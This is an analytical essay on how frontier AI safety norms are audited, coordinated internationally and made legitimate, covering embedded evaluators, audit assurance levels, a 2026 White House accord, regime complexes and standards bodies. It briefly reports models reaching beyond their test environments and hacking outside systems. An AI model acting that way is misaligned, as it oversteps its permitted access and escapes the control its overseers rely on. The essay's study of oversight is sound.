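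In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

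These arrangements soon produced a disagreement. In early November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Outsiders couldn't have found this error from public documents, because the evidence was in the company's internal data.

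On 10 November Anthropic said, in an amended filing for its share sale, that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI that accelerates progress. But it said it based this on expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones. So the company and METR still appear to differ over how much acceleration has already happened.

METR's assessment greatly improved visibility, since an outsider used internal data to correct a company in public. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and publishing evidence that speeds up AI research could make AI less safe, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement. The redactions hid little of importance in the spring but covered the most important evidence by November, so this problem may grow as companies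 learn more that they have reason to withhold.

METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. This removes the conflict of interest that corrupted the audits in Gujarat, but METR still depends on developers for access. A developer that dislikes an assessor's findings can offer less access next time, whereas a bank can't turn its examiners away because the law requires it to admit them.

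### How much can an audit establish?

"Audit" can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to permanent inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear.

| Level | Time | What the auditors see | What could still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, through an outside connection, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
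| 2 (moderate) | Months | Parts of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, interviews with staff | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Years | Everything, including weights and internal messages about safety, with continuous monitoring | Very elaborate deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Everything, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

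At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could say that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 perhaps during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

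According to Basu, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A level 1 auditor would probably have missed this, because they test the model and take most of what the company says on trust. A level 2 auditor, who reads decision records and interviews safety staff, would have had a reasonable chance of finding it.

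METR's position inside Anthropic probably falls between levels 2 and 3. Its access is deep and continuing, but level 3 also requires several accredited auditors and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports. That body would partly solve the redaction problem, because it could check whether the hidden evidence supported METR's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

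The risk of leaking secrets is probably a bigger obstacle to audits than money, especially if the same auditors work for several competitors. Safe procedures for sharing sensitive material could reduce that risk. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September, and an audit costing $5 million a year would be about one six-thousandth of that.

Auditors' conclusions go out of date quickly. A developer may change a model several times between annual audits, so Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to lapse when one of them changes. But there is no agreement on how large a change must be for the certificate to lapse.

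Auditors struggle to be independent because the field is so small. Brundage and colleagues note that in other industries an auditor is considered compromised if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist in frontier AI has only a handful of possible clients, so each of them might exceed that share. Many qualified experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, and call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that now assess developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from the growth of auditing, but they also have more experience of it than almost anyone else.

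### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the developers' industry association, did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into outside systems.
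- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the above.

The accord followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached beyond their test environments. It creates no new legal requirements but leaves open the possibility of later laws. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". In October the government's AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

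The companies and the task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines in December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

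The accord improves on the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that future promises be precise, suited to the companies that make them and open to public checking. The promise to hire an auditor by a certain date is precise, and journalists can find out in January who has kept it. The accord also covers a company's internal controls, not just its published models.

But the companies have not agreed on most of what determines an audit's value, including what auditors may see, how long they will stay and what qualifications they need. A three-week test and a multi-year inspection would both meet the December deadline. The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. An auditor could use that month to push for better standards, but if it helps write them, it will later be checking its own work.

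Each company sets those minimum standards for itself, so two developers could pass their audits with very different protections, as two chemical companies could under Responsible Care. Unlike the audit duties in some state laws, the pledges carry no penalty for a company that fails its audit or ignores the result. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the companies have not promised to publish the findings.

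## Does having many forums weaken safety?

No international body has authority over frontier AI, so developers face different norms from many institutions. Having many forums weakens safety when developers or governments can choose the most lenient one and ignore the rest, but does much less harm when they have to satisfy all of them.

Suppose four forums require 2, 5, 8 and 12 weeks of safety testing before a release. A developer that can choose which forum to follow would test for two weeks, while one that needs approval from all four would test for 12. Adding a fifth forum that requires only one week would cut the first developer's testing to one week and have no effect on the second's.

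### How overlapping institutions behave

For most of history, anyone could take a seed or a cutting from a wild plant and breed from it. During the twentieth century, governments turned plant genes into property. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) identified five sets of international rules for these genes, including a treaty on plant breeders' rights, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property and the UN convention on biodiversity. Different groups of countries and officials had negotiated them, and there was no agreed rule for which set prevailed when they conflicted.

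Raustiala and Victor expected that in such regime complexes, existing agreements would limit what negotiators could put into new ones. Governments and companies would take their case to whichever forum suited them best. Contradictions would appear where agreements overlapped, and negotiators who couldn't resolve them would write broad rules and leave the details for later. For frontier AI, countries might all agree that developers need "adequate safeguards" because each could decide for itself what "adequate" means.

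Overlapping forums can still produce firm norms on some subjects. *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* (Nye, 2014) compares seven internet issues by how coherent their norms were, how many actors accepted them and how well actors complied. It rates domain names and technical standards high on all three measures and espionage low on all of them. Nearly everyone gains from a working address system, whereas each government gains from spying on the others. Nye also sees an advantage in keeping the issues separate, since China and the United States can trade online while disagreeing about censorship.

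Victor and Keohane argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) that a regime complex, if it meets certain criteria, can be better than any comprehensive climate regime that governments could realistically agree on, because it adapts more easily. The table applies these criteria, taken from the Belfer Center's summary of *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010), to frontier AI.

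| Criterion | What it requires | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The parts are compatible and reinforce one another | Partly. Rules rarely contradict one another but differ greatly in strictness |
| Accountability | Actors answer to a set of standards and face sanctions for failing them | Yes in the EU, mostly no elsewhere |
| Effectiveness | Appropriate rules and reasonable compliance | Mixed. Leading developers keep the cheaper promises but have weakened their pledges to pause |
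| Determinacy | Rules clear enough to support costly, long-term investment | Weak. Each developer defines "acceptable risk" for itself |
| Sustainability | Only a large shock could undo the arrangement | Weak. President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order in his first week back in office, and companies can rewrite their own frameworks |
| Epistemic quality | Rules fit the science and can change with it | Mixed. Testers can update their methods quickly, but the science is immature |

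The Belfer Center's summary rated the climate arrangements of 2010 low on all six criteria. So Victor and Keohane were defending what a regime complex could become, and their argument gives little support to one that stays as weak as AI's.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner is more sceptical. In *Regime Proliferation and World Politics* (2007), he argued that adding institutions eventually makes outcomes depend less on rules and more on power. One clear set of rules gives weaker states some protection, because everyone can see when a powerful state breaks it. If there are several sets, the powerful state can break one and claim to be following another. Small states can also choose between institutions, but they are less able to create new ones or punish those who ignore them.

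Drezner tested this on a case that seemed to contradict it. In 2001 WTO members declared that patent rules should not stop countries from protecting public health, which poorer countries wanted so they could get cheaper medicines. For a while the powerful states could not easily move the issue to another forum, but the United States went on to negotiate stricter drug patent terms in trade agreements with individual countries.

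Drezner also described a more hopeful possibility in an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), that institutions improve because they have to compete for members. In *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (2009), he accepted that the effects on powerful actors were still open to debate.

These views can be reconciled if the effect of having many forums depends on whether they do the same job. Pratt (2018), in *Race to the Bottom?*, argued that forum shopping generally weakens cooperation when institutions are substitutes, but that its effect is different when they have distinct roles. A developer can choose the easier of two bodies that both certify models as safe, but can't use a body that tests models to replace one that collects incident reports.

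### One international body or many?

In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the idea. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that several institutions with different functions would emerge instead, and so far that prediction has been right.

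Cihon and colleagues used the history of other international regimes to weigh six considerations for and against a central body. Their historical lessons still apply, but their account of AI institutions is out of date because they published in February 2020, before any government had set up an AI safety institute or the European Commission had proposed the AI Act.

Centralisation gives rules more political weight. The WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Without a central authority, contradictions between treaties can last for decades. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, while climate negotiators were trying to cut such gases. Governments took almost 30 years to fix this.

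A single body also takes fewer resources to run and to take part in. Governments have signed hundreds of environmental agreements, many with their own meetings and reporting requirements, and poorer countries struggle to keep up with them. In AI, every new body has to compete for the same few technical experts.

Smaller groups reach agreement faster. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to cut them by 38%. Large institutions can also be slow to change, as the International Labour Organization found when it tried to reform its rule-making in the 1990s.

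Cihon and colleagues add that a central body's failure can be severe, whereas every part of a regime complex would have to fail at once to do the same damage. This argument is weaker for frontier AI because, if one careless developer can cause the harm, one lenient forum may be enough to allow it.

Strict rules also discourage countries from joining. Negotiators gave the 2015 Paris climate agreement few legal obligations so that the US president could join without Senate approval, and the United States has since left it twice. This trade-off between wide membership and strict rules is milder for frontier AI than for climate change, because only a few countries host frontier developers. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of those developers. However, countries with a technological lead have tended to oppose international limits, for example on autonomous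 weapons.

Forum shopping can help or hurt. Rich countries resisted attempts to deal with intellectual property in a UN trade body where developing countries had more influence, and moved the issue first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO. Campaigners against landmines used the same tactic when talks under a UN weapons convention disappointed them, backing a separate process that produced a ban in 1997.

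Separate bodies sometimes coordinate without a central authority. The WTO grew out of a looser 1947 trade agreement and many regional and bilateral deals, but this took almost half a century, which may be too slow for frontier AI.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that the details of a central body would matter more than centralisation itself. They warned that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it might block better attempts. They recommended watching existing institutions closely before deciding whether to centralise.

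More recent proposals are split on this. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that only a distributed system can respond to the pace of AI, so it proposes expanding the existing network of institutions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would set a threshold for the computing power used in training. Above that threshold, a network of safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development.

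The treaty would keep several testers, who could check one another, and remove the option of choosing an easier rule. But it would have to give the institutes powers that most of them lack even in their own countries. It would also need a compute threshold that governments could agree on, and the proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000.

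### Where China's proposed organisation fits

Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg (2025) produced the most complete mapping of the field, coding more than a hundred institutions. They found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026). By Pratt's argument, the weak division of labour is the most worrying finding, because institutions that do similar jobs are easier to substitute for one another. But the mapping covers AI governance in general, so it may overstate the overlap on frontier safety.

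Many governments take little part in these initiatives. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important ones, and that about a hundred countries had joined none.

China has offered such countries an alternative. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Guey and colleagues compared the proposal with 14 existing bodies and agreements. They scored each one's breadth from 0 (a small club) to 1 (open to all countries), and gave it one point each for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Their "orientation" score adds the emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts the emphasis on rights and safety, with possible scores from −2 to +3.

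| Body or agreement | Who can take part | Orientation | Breadth | Formal structure (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (proposed) | Any country | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UN dialogue on AI and its scientific panel | Any country | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Countries with shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 code of conduct and related work | Countries with shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
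| EU AI Act | EU members | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

The orientation score can mislead, because a body that stresses both development and safety gets the same score as one that stresses neither. The action plan China published when it announced WAICO lists "safety and controllability" among its principles. Guey and colleagues also acknowledge they have not yet tested whether other coders would give the same scores. The difference in who can join is clearer, since the Western-led bodies mostly expect members to share certain political values and WAICO would not.

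Guey and colleagues think WAICO is most likely to help developing countries form a common position and take it to larger forums. That would do little harm to safety, because it is a different job from testing frontier models. Safety would be at risk if WAICO wrote weaker standards of its own that developers could cite instead of stricter ones. In June 2026 WAICO had a host city and a statement of purpose, but its funding and decision-making process were still unclear.

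### Conflict, coordination and gaps in late 2026

Cihon and colleagues suggested monitoring whether different bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps in coverage.

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 research agenda by Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, expected legal inconsistencies because the major AI powers want different things. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to datasets of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 AI-related standards, and says that companies are unsure which to follow. But on frontier safety the rules mostly differ in scope and strictness, and a developer can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is subject to the EU's additional safety duties but falls below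 the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law, which does not stop the developer from doing what the EU requires.

The consequences of breaking a norm differ much more. A developer that hides a serious incident from the EU's AI Office risks a fine, whereas the White House task force only requests such reports. The participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise underestimated this difference in enforcement when they described divergence between countries as mostly a matter of language and infrastructure, though their view may be true of AI policy in general.

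Coordination is strongest among the safety institutes. Their international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US as members. In its first joint exercise, several institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. If these differences remained, a developer could choose the institute whose method gave the most reassuring score. The network's guidance on best practice should reduce this problem.

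The network also survived a change in political mood. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments had renamed that year's international summit from "AI Safety" to "AI Action", and Chesterman writes that many attendees saw it as closer to a trade show. The institutes' technical cooperation continued, perhaps because shared methods save each of them work. But China is not a member, and the network can't require any developer to act on its findings.

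In September 2026, 21 countries and the EU also issued a joint statement on AI. Such a statement can show which governments are willing to take a common position, but signing it requires little of them and gives them no new powers over developers. The statement is therefore weaker evidence of coordination than the institutes' joint tests.

The biggest gap concerns the most dangerous AI. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues wrote that international law did not clearly cover machines that can do every task better than people, and there is still no treaty on them. Chesterman thinks the main deficit is the lack of "red lines" for AI that people could not control or contain. The UN's scientific panel on AI first met in July 2026, but its job is to assess evidence, not to set rules. In the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments made commitments about their own laws but only "called on" technology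 companies to respect human rights.

Britain wants to fill part of this gap. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and plans to use that role to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

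The G20 is a sensible place to try, because both the United States and China belong to it. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so governments negotiating the compact face the same choice between breadth and depth as in the Paris Agreement. A promise to disclose incidents would be a real gain if each government then required its own developers to do so. Otherwise, the compact would only add to the hundreds of statements of principles that already exist.

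### Do lax rules or strict ones spread?

When countries' rules differ, companies may move to the most lenient country, and other governments may then loosen their own rules to keep companies from leaving. But strict rules can also spread. In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect". US law allowed California to set tighter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country, and later let other states adopt California's limits. By the mid-1990s a dozen eastern states had asked to do so. Carmakers wanted to sell in California's large market, and once they were building cleaner cars for it, they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere.

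The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a "Brussels effect", in which companies apply EU rules worldwide even though no other government requires it. The effect depends on a large market whose regulators are able and willing to set strict rules. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an article on the AI Act, highlights two further conditions. Companies must find it hard to move their business out of the market, and it must be difficult or expensive for them to run a separate version of their product for it.

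Frontier AI meets these conditions only partly. Training a leading model costs so much that a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. A precaution that changes training, or a safety test on the finished model, therefore benefits users everywhere. Release dates, content filters and reports to regulators are much easier to vary by country. In 2024 Meta withheld an image-processing model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, but released it elsewhere. A developer can also leave Europe more easily than a carmaker could leave California, because it has no dealerships to close.

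So far, no leading developer appears to have moved its headquarters to escape safety rules. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. Computing is easier to move. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, some Chinese companies used the same chips in data centres in other countries. An American rule that took effect in November 2026 is meant to prevent this. Export controls are not safety rules for developers, but the episode suggests that a company could avoid a strict rule on training by training its models in another country without moving its staff.

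The evidence that strict rules are spreading is also modest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code of practice, which looks like a Brussels effect, but they had written their own safety frameworks before the code existed. Signing it didn't stop them from weakening their pledges to pause. Some participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the EU's technical standards could become a de facto global benchmark that organisations outside the EU would find hard to influence. But none of those standards is specific to frontier models yet.

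The EU also softened some of its rules, without any developer leaving, when it postponed the duties for high-risk uses. But it kept its timetable for general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier safety. On balance, there is slightly more evidence that strict rules spread than that developers move to escape them, but both effects are small.

The AI Office has had the power to fine developers for only a few months, so developers have had little reason to react yet. Its first order to correct a frontier model would be better evidence of how they respond. The developer could change the model worldwide, add safeguards only for European users or withdraw from the European market, and only a worldwide change would protect people outside Europe.

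## Who has the right to set these norms?

No institution has an undisputed right to set safety norms for frontier AI. Developers know the most about the technology but nobody elected them, and a government's authority mostly ends at its borders. The lack of an undisputed authority matters for safety mainly where norms depend on voluntary acceptance, as most frontier norms do.

### Participation, procedure and results

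The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds for accepting a government's authority. Input legitimacy comes from participation, as when citizens elect the legislators who write a law. Output legitimacy comes from results, as when an unelected central bank keeps prices stable. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the governing process, including whether it is open, competent and free of corruption.

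If three developers wrote a testing standard in private and it prevented a serious accident, the standard would have legitimacy from its results (output legitimacy) but little from participation (input legitimacy) or procedure (throughput legitimacy). Schmidt argued that wide participation can partly make up for poor results, and good results for narrow participation, but that a good procedure cannot make up for lacking both. A bad procedure damages the other two kinds of legitimacy. For example, Sweden's standards institute annulled its vote on Microsoft's document format because a company had voted twice, regardless of the format's quality.

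Output legitimacy is hard to establish for frontier safety because the result people want is the absence of a catastrophe. Ten years without an AI-assisted biological attack might mean that the norms worked or that nobody tried.

### A standard for bodies without voters

The World Trade Organization makes rules for most of the world, but there is no world electorate to approve them. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, proposed a standard for such institutions. They distinguish between whether people believe an institution has the right to rule, which a survey could show, and whether it has that right, which takes a moral argument.

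Buchanan and Keohane think the consent of states is not enough to make a global institution legitimate, because many governments oppress the people they claim to speak for, and a weak democracy would often lose too much by staying out of an institution like the WTO. They also reject global democracy as a requirement, since there is no worldwide political community to support it. They don't require an institution to be fully just either, because people disagree about what justice demands and progress towards it depends on working institutions.

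Their own standard has three main criteria. An institution must not persist in serious injustices, such as violating the least controversial human rights. It must provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and it must live up to its own stated goals and procedures. They also presume that an institution is illegitimate if it lacks the ongoing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. Because people disagree about what an institution's goals should be, outsiders need enough information to criticise and revise those goals.

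Buchanan and Keohane wrote about institutions created by states, but most of their standard for legitimacy also fits private ones. An industry authority for frontier AI would probably be better than no rules, though perhaps worse than a competent public regulator. The standard's information requirement would be harder to meet, because developers hold most of the evidence and have commercial and safety reasons to keep some of it secret.

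### ICANN after the American government let go

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, is the most developed attempt to build this kind of legitimacy outside government. It decides which domain endings exist, such as .org and .bank, and contracts with the companies that run them. It also coordinates the master list of those endings and allocates large blocks of internet addresses to regional registries, but it does not control what websites publish.

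Until 2016 ICANN managed the master list under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which approved every change. Other governments disliked one country having this role. In 2014 the United States offered to give it up, provided no government or intergovernmental body took it over. ICANN's participants spent about two years designing a replacement, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

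The replacement gave legal powers to an "Empowered Community" of five groups, which represent address registries, managers of country domains such as .uk, makers of policy for general domains such as .com, individual users and governments. Together, they can reject ICANN's budget, block changes to its fundamental bylaws and remove directors. Recalling the whole board normally takes the support of four groups, with no more than one objecting.

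ICANN's community has approved changes to the fundamental bylaws, but by the mid-2020s it had not rejected a budget or removed a director. The threat of using these powers may be enough to restrain the board, but two disputes over .org, which many charities use, suggest the powers are hard to use. In 2019 ICANN removed the cap on .org prices, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments it received opposed the change. An independent panel later found that ICANN had breached its bylaws, partly by deciding in private, but left the remedy to the board. Later in 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the company that runs .org to a private equity firm for $1.1 billion. ICANN blocked the sale in April 2020, about two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to.

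The community did not use its formal powers in either case. California's attorney general, who oversees the state's non-profits, may have had more influence over the sale than any of the five groups. An AI standards body could copy ICANN's rules for removing directors, but it would also need organised groups able to use them. The people at risk from frontier AI have no organisation like the address registries to represent them.

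### How much does "multistakeholder" mean?

ICANN's supporters call it a multistakeholder institution. Global Partners Digital's *New study published on multistakeholder governance* quotes a definition of the model in which affected parties can take part but "no single interest can unilaterally capture control". Raymond and DeNardis (2015) found in *Multistakeholderism* that people apply the label to very different distributions of power.

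Raymond and DeNardis count four classes of participant: states, intergovernmental organisations, companies and civil society. A process is multistakeholder if it includes at least two of these classes, which gives 11 combinations. Within each combination, the participants may have similar powers, as voters do, or different ones, as a legislature and a court do, so there are 22 possible forms. Raymond and DeNardis also found that internet governance often does not live up to its multistakeholder rhetoric.

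One of their examples is the UN working group that wrote an influential definition of internet governance in 2005. The definition gave roles to governments, companies and civil society. But most of the group's 40 members were senior government officials, the United States chose not to take part, and the leading bodies that kept the internet running had no representatives. Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, also objects that some processes have adopted the label without being very open.

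For an AI body, it is more useful to ask who can propose a rule, block one or dismiss the people in charge than to ask whether the body is "multistakeholder". The EU's code of practice could be called multistakeholder, for example, but its independent chairs had the final say over the text.

### Encrypted video and a resignation

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which had failed to agree on Do Not Track, approved a much more contentious standard, Encrypted Media Extensions, in 2017. Film and television companies wanted browsers to play copy-protected video without separate plug-ins, and the standard specifies how a web page communicates with the decryption software a browser uses.

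The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, objected that bypassing such software can be illegal in the United States and elsewhere, even to look for security flaws or adapt a video for blind people. It proposed that members promise not to sue people who did this for legitimate reasons, but the W3C did not require the promise. Tim Berners-Lee, the W3C's director, approved the standard in July. The EFF appealed, and members upheld the decision by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. The EFF resigned on the day the W3C published the standard.

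The W3C had followed its rules, so the EFF's complaint was about who those rules served. Most voters were organisations that could afford membership, while security researchers and disabled viewers mostly had no vote. Supporters replied that the main browsers had already built the feature, so rejecting the standard would not have removed it. They were probably right about that, since browsers kept using the standard after the EFF left. But opponents had also raised a safety problem, because researchers who fear a lawsuit may not look for flaws. Outside researchers who test AI models face a similar risk when a developer's terms of service forbid bypassing safeguards.

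### Private rules that become law

When a private standard has legal effect, people outside the standards body may need to read it to know their rights. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys such as chemistry sets and one on testing products for nickel. The Commission refused because standards bodies own the copyright and sell copies.

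The EU's Court of Justice overturned the refusal to disclose the standards in March 2024, in case C-588/21 P. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because legislation gives them legal effects, including the presumption that a product which follows them is safe. It therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure. A parent who thinks a chemistry set is dangerous, for example, can't easily challenge that presumption without reading the standard.

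The court did not abolish the copyright or order the standards bodies to publish everything free online. Even so, ISO and IEC sued the Commission over access to European standards based on their own. They depend partly on sales, and if free access reduced that income, they might rely more on members' fees. Large companies could pay those most easily, so free access could make it harder for small organisations to help write standards.

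The judgment also covers only the finished text. A citizen can now ask for the EU's first harmonised AI standard, but the drafts and the names of the people who wrote them remain much harder to obtain.

### Who is missing from the frontier AI talks?

Most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophic AI failure have no part in writing the norms meant to prevent it. Many governments are also left out, partly because Western-led bodies mostly choose members that share their values. Guey and colleagues describe this as accepting a smaller membership to gain cohesion, while bodies open to any state, such as China's proposed AI organisation, accept weaker norms to include more states.

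The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 came from a much smaller group. The king planned to bring about 30 senior industry figures to a private meeting in Scotland in September, and government ministers were also invited, according to *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026). Civil society was also represented, according to *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, organised the meeting and then ran the talks that produced the text.

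The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) calls those talks "confidential". It lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other large technology companies, as well as from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy, but names no Chinese developer. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* quotes the king as referring to "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but outsiders don't know what the disagreement was about. The EU's code, by contrast, went through three published drafts.

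The ten principles include keeping humans in control and making AI "safe, honest and transparent by design", but they provide no means of enforcement. It is also unclear who has promised to follow them. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes several companies as signatories, while Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, points out that there is no list of signatories.

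Secrecy may have helped rivals speak frankly. The Ditchley Foundation says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and a document that claims no authority needs little legitimacy. How it was written would matter more if a government or standards body later cited it as society's agreed view.

An American standards body funded by industry would need much more legitimacy, especially if developers had to pass its tests before selling a model. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let such a body set international standards. They also think the public would distrust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Nguyen is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), so these concerns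 extend beyond campaigners. The NSA's role in a flawed encryption standard also gives allies a reason to be careful.

Nguyen and colleagues want reserved seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protected funding for assessments of privacy and other rights. There is little evidence that reserved seats produce safer standards, but they may make foreign governments more willing to accept the results. Adding inequality and jobs to the standards body's work is riskier because, although it might win public support, it would take money and attention from tests for catastrophic dangers, which few other organisations can run.

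### Does legitimacy make AI safer?

Buchanan and Keohane argue that people who accept an institution's authority have a reason to follow its rules even when they dislike a particular one. Moral commitment may last longer than support based on self-interest, which can disappear when circumstances change.

An experiment supports part of this. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) had people play a prisoner's dilemma and vote on whether to fine anyone who cheated a cooperating partner. A computer sometimes overrode the vote and made the choice instead. The fine increased cooperation more when the players had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it, even after allowing for differences between those who voted for and against it.

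In the compliance condition, acceptance works like an increase in R, the private benefit of complying. When complying cost 100, being caught in a breach cost 400 and R was 20, outsiders had to catch 20% of breaches to make compliance worthwhile. If a company's staff also valued following a fair rule at 20, R would rise to 40 and catching 15% would be enough. But if a race raised the cost of complying to 300, the same increase in R would only lower the required rate from 70% to 65%. Legitimacy can therefore support a norm that is fairly inexpensive to follow, such as reporting incidents, but probably can't make a company delay a valuable release.

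Legitimacy may matter more for information sharing. Indonesia, one of the countries worst hit by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization's laboratory network around the start of 2007. It objected that companies were using shared samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Other countries then had less information about a dangerous virus, and governments did not agree on new sharing rules until 2011. A government that thinks an AI safety network serves its rivals could likewise keep quiet about a dangerous model or a serious incident.

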